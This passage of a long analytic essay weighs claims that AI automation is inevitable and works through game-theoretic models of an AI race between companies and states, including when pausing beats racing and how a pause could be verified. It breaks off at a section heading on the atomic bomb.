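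Neither Heilbroner's order nor Bostrom's box explains why a society would end up with a technology it doesn't want. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in 2015, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete in war and trade. Those that adopt powerful technologies, and organize themselves to use them, tend to conquer or outgrow the others, or the others copy them to survive. Much the same happened to Alexander's artistic rats. Dafoe thought the result depended on the scale of the study. A historian studying one factory over ten years will see people making choices about technology, but across continents and centuries will mostly see what survived the competition.

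*Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, makes a related argument about states, most of which rely on technology from abroad. States adopt it to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so their leaders do more to speed up adoption when competition between states is stronger. If so, the pressure that Dafoe describes varies with how threatened states feel, which governments can influence to some extent. The mechanism also favours only technologies that strengthen their adopters, so it gives no reason to expect a technology that ruins its owner to last, although a government could adopt one before discovering the harm.

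Many scholars reject technological determinism. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies, the academic field most concerned with the question, has "conclusively rejected" it. But they define determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society, which is more extreme than anything Heilbroner or Dafoe defended. It also differs from Mechanize's main claim, which is about what shapes technology.

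### What simultaneous invention can show

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, call it a false choice whether to build AI agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do their jobs. They argue that agents will be so much more useful that somebody will build them, and a developer can only decide whether to hurry the change along or leave it to others.

Mechanize bases its argument on what it calls the tech tree, in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. In its view, people discover this tree rather than design it. Its first evidence is that inventors who have never heard of each other often invent the same thing.

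The sociologist Robert Merton, whom Barnett and colleagues quote, thought it was normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, and that the discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a preliminary notice for an almost identical design the same day. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran a jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April.

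Such cases are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up, the world would still have had Héroult's aluminium. That supports step 2 of the inevitability argument, that several parties can build the technology. But nobody in France or the United States was trying to prevent aluminium smelting, so the example doesn't show what would have happened if both countries had banned it.

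Counting inventions is also a problem because the count leaves out whatever nobody invented. Mechanize seems at first to have an answer. If an average of three teams would independently hit on each possible invention, and the actual number varies by chance, we can use the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for chance events of this kind. It gives two or more teams for about 80 per cent of possible inventions, one for 15 per cent and none for 5 per cent. So where multiple discovery is common, inventors probably miss very little.

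That calculation assumes that people look equally hard for everything. Suppose there are also a hundred possible inventions that nobody looks for, because they seem useless or repugnant, or because the law forbids them. Nobody finds them, so the record of inventions is unchanged. Merton's pattern therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that when many capable people want to invent something that is feasible, one of them will soon succeed. This still suggests that a single AI company could not stop the technology by giving up, but we can infer little from it about a technology that most of those people had agreed not to pursue.

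Mechanize's most recent example is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. The short delay fits their view that inventions follow quickly once the conditions are right. But Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips people decide to buy, so the conditions resulted partly from earlier choices.

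In *Technocalvinism*, a point-by-point reply to Mechanize, Luke Drago stresses the choices that shaped AI's development. Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, named the essay's outlook after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He notes that Google published the design behind today's language models when it could have kept it secret, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. Mechanize could reply that another laboratory would have done the same a few years later. The two sides would then disagree about how many years sooner these decisions will bring general AI, which nobody can settle by rerunning history.

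### The Aztecs, the Spanish and the wheel

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors had been separated from those of the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, used money and the concept of zero, and had kings, nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues explain these similarities by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Similarly, vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina.

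Most of the items on this list are very broad, and several are institutions rather than technologies. A list of differences would be just as easy to write, and could include the ocean-going ships that brought Cortés to Mexico. History also offers only a few independent cases, because peoples across Europe and Asia had exchanged ideas for thousands of years. Spain, for instance, got zero from India by way of Arabic mathematics.

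Heilbroner's own sources also fit poorly with the idea of a single best method. To show that inventions come in clusters, he quoted a count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explode. Drago makes the same point about evolution, noting that spiders have eight eyes while people have two, and that most species survive without flying.

Drago's best counterexample is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilizations arrived at. The peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. Some historians think they had no carts because they had no suitable animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas,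 which they loaded with packs but never harnessed to carts.

The historians' explanation is still partly convincing, because a handcart helps much less than an ox-cart, particularly on steep ground. Mechanize can also cite it in its own defence, since Barnett and colleagues claim only that societies converge when they face similar problems with similar resources. And the Spanish did eventually bring wheeled transport to Mexico, as Dafoe's mechanism predicts.

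Drago anticipates the reply that every useful technology arrives eventually. If any missing technology can be explained as "not yet" invented, he says, no evidence could refute the thesis. He adds that the spread of a technology from one society to another doesn't show that the second would have invented it on its own. He also cites technologies that disappeared for many centuries. Greeks in the second century BC built a geared computer to track the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders went nearly two thousand years without the recipe for Roman concrete.

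The two cases show that "soon after it becomes possible" can be wrong by fifteen centuries. They do not prove that people can do without a useful technology for ever. Nobody chose the delays, so they are better evidence against a fixed timetable than for deliberate control.

### Technologies with no good substitute

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments stopped human cloning and that the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power. But they argue that restraint is easy when an alternative works about as well and is nearly as cheap, as when a country burns coal or gas instead of using nuclear power. They consider the real test to be a technology with unique abilities, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and stockpiled despite international efforts to limit them.

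The distinction is sensible, since a person who gives up butter when margarine costs the same has not shown much self-control. But the distinction also greatly reduces the number of cases that can count as evidence, and Drago complains that it narrows the claim. The essay first claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later claims only that those with quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages are sure to appear.

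The essay also cites three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

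In all three cases, a government was trying to contain something that already existed and that others could copy, not deciding whether to create it. The cases are a fair warning about AI models that anyone can download, but much weaker evidence about a system that no one has trained and only a few companies could afford to train. The list also leaves out successes. China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries by punishing disclosure with death, although the secret was enormously valuable.

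Drago's most serious objection is that no evidence could refute the thesis, even in its narrower form. A defender can take any technology that people build as proof that its advantage was decisive, and say of any they don't build that the advantage was too small or too slow. The essay's handling of cloning shows the danger. Barnett and colleagues say cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but set it aside because a cloning programme would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country an edge, and only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible.

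Mechanize may be right about cloning, because a child takes some twenty years to grow up and a government that wants an advantage now will look elsewhere. The thesis could also be tested if someone judged how large and how quick a technology's advantage would be before knowing whether anyone built it. If a technology scored high on both and several countries could build it, but none did for decades, that would count against the thesis. The essay offers no such scores, and Mechanize already knew the outcomes of its examples.

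Another weakness of Mechanize's test is that people can create substitutes. For a long time there was no cheap replacement for fossil fuels, and by this test nobody could have expected countries to give them up. Governments then subsidized solar and wind power for years while they were still uneconomic. Manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it. Renewable electricity can now compete with fossil fuels on cost, and governments did not have to ban coal first to get there. Drago takes this as proof that people can steer technology.

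This is his strongest argument. Whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people have chosen to develop, so it can't be a fixed limit on their choices. Mechanize's best answer is that electricity from a wind turbine does the same work as electricity from coal, but an AI that leaves part of the work to people could not match one that needs no people.

### From better tools to full automation

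The essay supports that answer with an example about cleaning rooms. A company could give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, or it could build a robot that cleans the room alone. A cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots and send them to a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to almost every job, since a machine could in principle do any task. They expect tools to help workers for a while, but they think AI that replaces workers will be far more competitive and that somebody will build it.

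The example shows why a company might prefer a robot that works well and is cheap enough, but not when robots will meet those conditions or that the law will permit them in every job. The essay also says that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world, but this assumes that other nations go ahead. If every nation refused, none would fall behind, although all would forgo the growth.

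Drago disputes the economics. He wants developers to build AI that makes people more productive, which he thinks could improve quickly because there are many more individual customers than companies looking to replace staff. His proposals include models that act for one person and draw on that person's knowledge, cheap models that small businesses can run on their own machines, and powerful systems for narrow scientific problems, like the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

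Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. Some of his confidence came from the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. He also concedes that if enough people lose their jobs first, they will have too little money to be attractive customers, and tools for workers could become too expensive to compete. His plan therefore depends on acting early. He has a commercial interest too, since Workshop Labs is building the personal models he recommends. But if his kind of AI could stay competitive for even a decade or two, governments and investors would have a real choice about which kind to support.

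### Whether humanity can become better at choosing

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the essay's determinism leaves out the possibility that large groups of people could become better at acting on purpose. He grants that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but he thinks it is becoming more coordinated, and that a civilization able to form intentions and carry them out could decide which technologies to develop. He describes a race in which some people are building tools for coordination and AI that gives humans more power, while others are making human labour worthless as fast as they can.

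Heilbroner made a similar point in 1967, when he expected determinism to remain a problem until the public gained far more control over technology. For both of them, Mechanize's image of a stream in a valley describes a society with weak institutions. This is a good reply to the claim that humanity *cannot* choose its technologies, because past failures to coordinate don't prove that people will always fail. Even Dafoe's mechanism would weaken if states found a way to compete less fiercely.

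It is less convincing as a forecast. Kulveit gives no measure of the trend he sees, and institutions that take a century to mature would be little use against a technology that companies hope to finish within years. Coordination tools may also need advanced AI to work well. But humanity does not need to become a single agent in every respect to slow down one technology. If Borretti is right that only two companies are at the frontier, coordinating them and the governments that could take their place might be enough.

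### A fixed order with open dates

Barnett and colleagues concede more than their title suggests. They accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and deny only that governments can forgo it entirely. They dismiss a delay of one generation in the case of cloning, but a delay of 25 years in AI would affect who controls the technology, how well anyone understands it and whether many people now living ever see it.

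Even if inventions always came in the same order, that order would not determine what people do with them. The United States landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, then stopped. Drago uses the Moon programme to argue that a government can bring a technology forward by decades when the market would not. Mechanize could fairly answer that speeding up a technology is easier than refusing it. Still, as Drago says, people can build stronger defences without first building stronger weapons. If governments can speed up some technologies, they can put defences in place before the dangers arrive, which may be worth nearly as much as refusing the dangerous technology.

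*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, who thinks that how a society produces things largely predicts what kind of society it will be. It responds to the image of the stream by pointing out that much water is not in the sea, and that some has been frozen for more than a million years. It also compares how British colonies became independent. On this account, the empire was too costly to last, so independence was coming in any case. But Canada and Australia got there slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. A correct prediction that British rule would end would have left out what mattered most to the people living through it.

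Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs if they want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Drago argues that if the outcome were certain, nobody would need to work for it. He compares the founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. The founders have a good answer to this. The outcome can be certain even if its date is not, so a new engineer may make it happen sooner.

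That answer implies that people can choose the date, so whether to bring it forward is a normative question. Barnett and colleagues treat it as one, arguing separately that full automation is desirable, mainly because they expect it to bring wealth and medical cures, and that people should therefore hasten it. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that they give this case only a paragraph and a half, even though going faster leaves society less time to prepare and so increases every risk of the transition.

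## When rivals gain by racing and when they gain by stopping: the formal models

Barnett and colleagues warn that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall behind. That gives a nation a reason to race only if falling behind would be worse for it than the dangers of racing. Several researchers have built mathematical models that include both the risk of falling behind and the risk of disaster, and have used them to calculate how likely or how harmful a disaster must be before a purely selfish rival would do better by stopping.

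### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

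Precautions therefore slow a team down. A team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a weaker team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

The winning team gets a payoff of 1 if its AI succeeds, a team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

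Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams are then in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it expects to gain ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least as large as *en*, they take full precautions.

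With five teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4. Each has one chance in five of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each would have the same chance of winning but an expected payoff of 0.2. This is a coordination failure, because competition makes every team worse off without improving any team's chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everybody's. When µ is 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster, in per cent:

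| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 45 |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here, with one exception. At higher values of µ, where capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability. This is because only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

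Surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know one another's capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below the leader's. As long as the leader's level is above 0.3, the runner-up gains by doing this, because even a small chance of success is better than the 0 it gets if the leader wins. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it could take every precaution.

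Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals merge, share discoveries and build trust. They also saw a case for keeping capabilities secret when enmity or capability is high, though they admitted that secrecy could make trust harder to build.

Teams in this model choose how carefully to build but cannot decline to build, so the model assumes step 4 of the inevitability argument, that somebody will build the technology. It also limits enmity to 1, so at maximum enmity a disaster is no worse for a team than coming second. If the disaster could be human extinction, this assumption leaves out the main reason for stopping.

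### A model in which states can pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, kept the assumption that somebody will build the technology, but they let states pause first to make it safe, and they let a disaster be far worse than losing the race. In their model, which they released in May 2026, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. Four quantities determine what they should do:

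- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage in things like computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the two states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If *C* is 3, each state's payoff in that disaster is −3, whichever of them caused it.
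- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably a lead or a sprint brings victory. When σ is close to 0, the state that is even slightly ahead is sure to win.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it has built, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. They chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. Typical forecasts of the chance of human extinction are around 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. The 15 per cent figure is a reasonable guess, but the results depend heavily on it.

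Some of the team have a stake in the answer. Two of them, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Aguirre himself wants humanity not to build it. Dung is also a co-author. Anyone can check the algebra, but there is more reason to be careful about the inputs.

### A worked example with equal rivals

In a simplified version of their model, two states are exactly equal, the winner takes everything, and σ is so small that a state racing alone is certain to win.

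If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so each expects 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85 per cent chance of a safe win and a 15 per cent chance of disaster, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The other state gains nothing from its rival's success but shares in any disaster, so it expects −0.15*C*. If both race, each wins half the time. The risk of disaster is still 15 per cent because only the winner's system matters, so each state expects 0.425 − 0.15*C*.

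| What happens | A's payoff | If *C* = 1 | If *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A races alone | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15*C* | 0.275 | −0.025 |
| A pauses alone | −0.15*C* | −0.15 | −0.45 |

When *C* is 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 0.7 instead of 0.5 by racing against a rival that pauses, and 0.275 instead of −0.15 by racing against one that races. When *C* is 3, it becomes an assurance game, in which A prefers to pause if B will, because pausing gives A 0.5 and racing gives it 0.4. The game changes where 0.85 − 0.15*C* equals 0.5, at a *C* of about 2.33.

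But mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large *C* is. If B races, A gets 0.425 more by racing too. If A pauses alone in this example, it gives up its own chance of winning without making the world safer, since B will certainly win and take the same 15 per cent risk.

So each state needs some confidence that the other will pause, but less if the disaster would be worse. If *C* is 3, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 81 per cent likely to pause. If *C* is 10, 27 per cent is enough.

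The answer is just as sensitive to the probability of disaster. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, *C* would have to be above 9 to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but at a 30 per cent risk it would only have to be above about 0.67.

The payoff for a mutual pause is 0.5, the average of winning and losing, because one of the states still builds superintelligence after both have paused. A permanent moratorium would be worth 0.5 only to a state that rated the present world halfway between victory and defeat. A state that rated the present at 0.2 would prefer to stop only if *C* exceeded 4.33.

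### What the full model adds

In the full model, σ is above 0, so a state that pauses may still win. Pausing alone then does some good, because the more careful state has a chance of winning. If *C* is high enough, a state should pause even when it knows its rival is racing.

Roussel and colleagues describe four "strategic worlds", and the formulas in their appendix show when each occurs. The table assumes that the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. The right-hand column is for a state with a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

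| World | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption: both race | *C* below 1.59 | *C* below 1.35 |
| Trust: both pause if each expects the other to | 1.59 to 8.86 | does not occur |
| Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races | does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Safe Harmony: both pause | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

The simplified example has no counterpart to subversion. A leader who pauses while the other state races still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, so it can be careful. The laggard has only a 12 per cent chance if both pause but 38 per cent if it races while the leader pauses, so at a middling *C* it takes the risk of racing.

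A clear lead can therefore help or hurt. If *C* is 2, equal rivals could agree to stop, but a laggard would race. If *C* is 5, equal rivals still have to trust each other, but a clear leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then does best to pause too. So how well it works for a country to build up a lead in order to have room to be careful depends on how dangerous the country behind thinks the technology is.

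More uncertainty favours pausing. If σ rises to 0.2, the two thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. Roussel and colleagues attribute this to doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but that doesn't quite match their formulas, in which one of the two states always builds it. Instead, a higher σ means that winning depends more on luck, so a state gains less by racing. Against an equal rival that pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

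The model also leaves out what states lose by waiting. In it, a mutual pause removes the danger without changing either state's odds of winning, so both states always prefer it to a mutual race. Real governments might not, if they want the medicines or economic growth sooner. Roussel and colleagues note that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, takes account of what states earn from AI along the way. Those earnings give them a reason to keep going even if they never reach the finish. By contrast, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a model of the race to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and concluded that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

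Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The states in their model choose only once, whereas real states could reconsider every year and might pause only until getting ahead offered more benefit than further safety work. The model has only two states, and the researchers expect that adding more would make a pause harder to sustain. The race ends when one state wins, although the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence and lose control of it.

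### Racing and having a reason to race

Before this model, Grace (2022) used simple numbers in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to show that a high enough risk changes the game. In an ordinary arms race between two players, each player who builds weapons loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. Building alone therefore brings a net gain of 9, and if both build, each loses 1. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does.

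Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything they have, 10 units each. A player who builds alone loses 1 unit on average, so it is better not to build if the other player doesn't. If the other player does build, a player loses 6 units on average by joining in and 10 by holding back. With these payoffs, the game becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster is above 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent a player should refuse to build even if the other goes ahead.

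Grace says these numbers are made up. They make extinction no worse than being robbed, so they probably make racing look too attractive. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, allows the two outcomes to have different values. In its model, a 10 per cent chance of doom is enough to turn the race into an assurance game if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1 per cent chance is enough if doom is 99 times as bad.

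One reader of the essay objected that winning might be as good as doom is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values. Stopping would then make sense only if the chance of doom were above 50 per cent. This position is consistent, and no model can refute it, because it is a value judgement. But the usual case for racing is about national security, and a government that wants above all to survive has good reason to regard extinction as much worse than victory is good.

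Grace also questions whether racing is the best response to a rival that is already racing. In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between capability and safety, and half of any safety work also helps the other side. Grace gives an example in which unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a side that spends everything on safety has no chance of winning. Spending everything on safety is still the best choice, because it gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is better than having an even chance of winning with a dangerous system.

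That conclusion depends on the rival being willing and able to use the research. It still shows that the other models make an important assumption, that a team's precautions protect only its own AI. If much safety research can be shared, falling behind is less disastrous, and sharing that research is more useful than racing for a state that believes its rival will never stop.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race without having a good reason to. This is a reply to the many people who find the points above hard to accept because the companies say they are racing and act like it. Several cities might each be hauling a huge wooden horse through their gates, trying to get it in before their enemies get theirs in. If nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, seeing other cities pull is not a good enough reason to pull.

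This is a good answer to anyone who infers that racing is rational because people are racing. It is less reassuring as a forecast, because people can race even when it is a mistake, just as the Trojans pulled the horse in. The people making the decision may also face different payoffs from everybody else. Grace pointed out in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people, but it matters a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or money.

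### Whether the winner would dominate the loser

States have most reason to race if the winner takes everything. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1 and σ is 0.1, equal rivals can agree to pause once *C* is above 0.81, about half the previous threshold. Once *C* is above 5.9, each should pause even if its rival races.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that AGI would bring lasting dominance. A state might need AI many levels ahead of its rival's, for example at level 30 when the rival's is at level 15, whereas the usual assumption is that some level of AI beats everything below it. Such a large lead could be hard to build if, as some analysts think, each advance takes more computing power than the last, while competitors can catch up by training their systems on the leader's outputs.

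Rivals could also steal the leader's model. Security experts use a five-level scale, and a company at level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three. If stealing failed, a desperate rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The best reply is that AI systems could start improving themselves so quickly that a small lead becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but point out that it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would dominate.

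They make their case by changing the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma they started from. They cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance is uncertain. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint. They then raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can reduce the dangers further, and the result is an assurance game. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so they illustrate the argument without adding evidence for it. Someone who thinks dominance is likely and control is easy can keep the original payoffs.

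The political scientist James Fearon also doubts that the winner would dominate. He argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure. They compare people speculating about what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their point is fair, but it applies equally to people who are confident that the winner would dominate.

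If dominance is likely, that is also a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman fear that a race could bring war, because a state that expects to lose everything has a strong motive to attack before its rival finishes. Rendall and colleagues think this is uncertain. The United States and China might avoid war because both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries already have a dangerous dispute over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't include war in any of its payoffs. Adding it would make racing less attractive, but it would also make a pause more fragile if either side suspected cheating.

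### Whether China is racing

In an assurance game, the best choice depends on what the rival is doing, so it matters whether China is trying to build superintelligence first. American politicians and companies often assume that it is. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Rendall and colleagues reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and found it far from clear that the United States and China are in such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded nuclear weapons, and in public, at least, China does not obviously talk or act as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that people and organizations linked to the United States created almost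 all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes this story. The United States has not consistently acted as if it is racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling powerful chips to China.

Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited this when he argued that an American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. Alibaba's plans show that at least one Chinese firm would have to change course under a moratorium, but they don't establish what the Chinese government intends.

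Public evidence is also limited, because a government racing in secret would try to hide it. Rendall and colleagues can fairly say that nobody has shown that China is racing for superintelligence, but they haven't shown that it isn't, and two of the three had already argued against racing in 2025. Still, the burden of proof should fall on those who use a Chinese race to justify an American one. An American government that races as a precaution could cause the race it fears, because China might join if it believes the United States has started one.

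In the worked example with *C* at 3, the United States should pause if it is at least 81 per cent confident that China will. Rendall and colleagues' evidence is a good reason to reject the assumption that China will certainly race, but it would not make a cautious government close to 81 per cent confident that China would stay out for years, particularly if one side seemed close to succeeding. To be that confident, a government would need some agreement and a way to check compliance.

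### Whether leaders see the danger

The models assume that both states know the true value of *C*, but governments act on their own estimates, which may differ. Suppose that in the worked example one government puts *C* at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would rather avoid a race, but if it knows that its rival will race, it does best to race as well.

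A leader may also rank the outcomes differently. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could return in an AI race. A leader who believed the slogan would put *C* at 0 or lower, and at that level equal rivals always race in Roussel and colleagues' main examples.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking companies to pause training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Britain, the United States and others then set up AI safety institutes. In a 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

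This list shows that concern has spread, but not that any government now considers the cost, *C*, high enough to stop. A government can open a safety institute and still want its companies to win. The official actions on the list date from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has since cited foreign competition as a reason against regulating AI, and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. On their account, the US government's perceived *C* may well have fallen while the public's rose.

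### Checking that a rival has stopped

A treaty in an assurance game needs no penalties, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the main difficulty is still assuring each side that the other is complying. Roussel and colleagues likewise say that a moratorium might fail because nobody could verify it, even if it were in every state's interest.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are fairly hopeful about this for now, because training the most advanced AI takes very large data centres, which are hard to hide. They also want strong penalties for cheating, in case the temptation is greater than they think. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and inspectors could not find every computer capable of that.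 If so, a pause that is easy to check today will become harder to check each year, and it would be most useful for gaining time for safety research.

Inspections could also cause harm if they revealed too much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are. In an assurance game, by contrast, states are safer when they learn that their rivals have stopped. An inspector could in principle show that a rival has stopped without showing how close it is, by confirming that a data centre is not training a new model while keeping secret how good the existing ones are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call designing such checks a central research challenge.

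## The atomic and hydrogen bombs: what the race forced and what people decided

A government that races because its rival might be racing can end up being the only one racing. This happened to the United States in the Second World War, when it set out to build an atomic bomb before Germany could.

### A race against a project Germany had shelved

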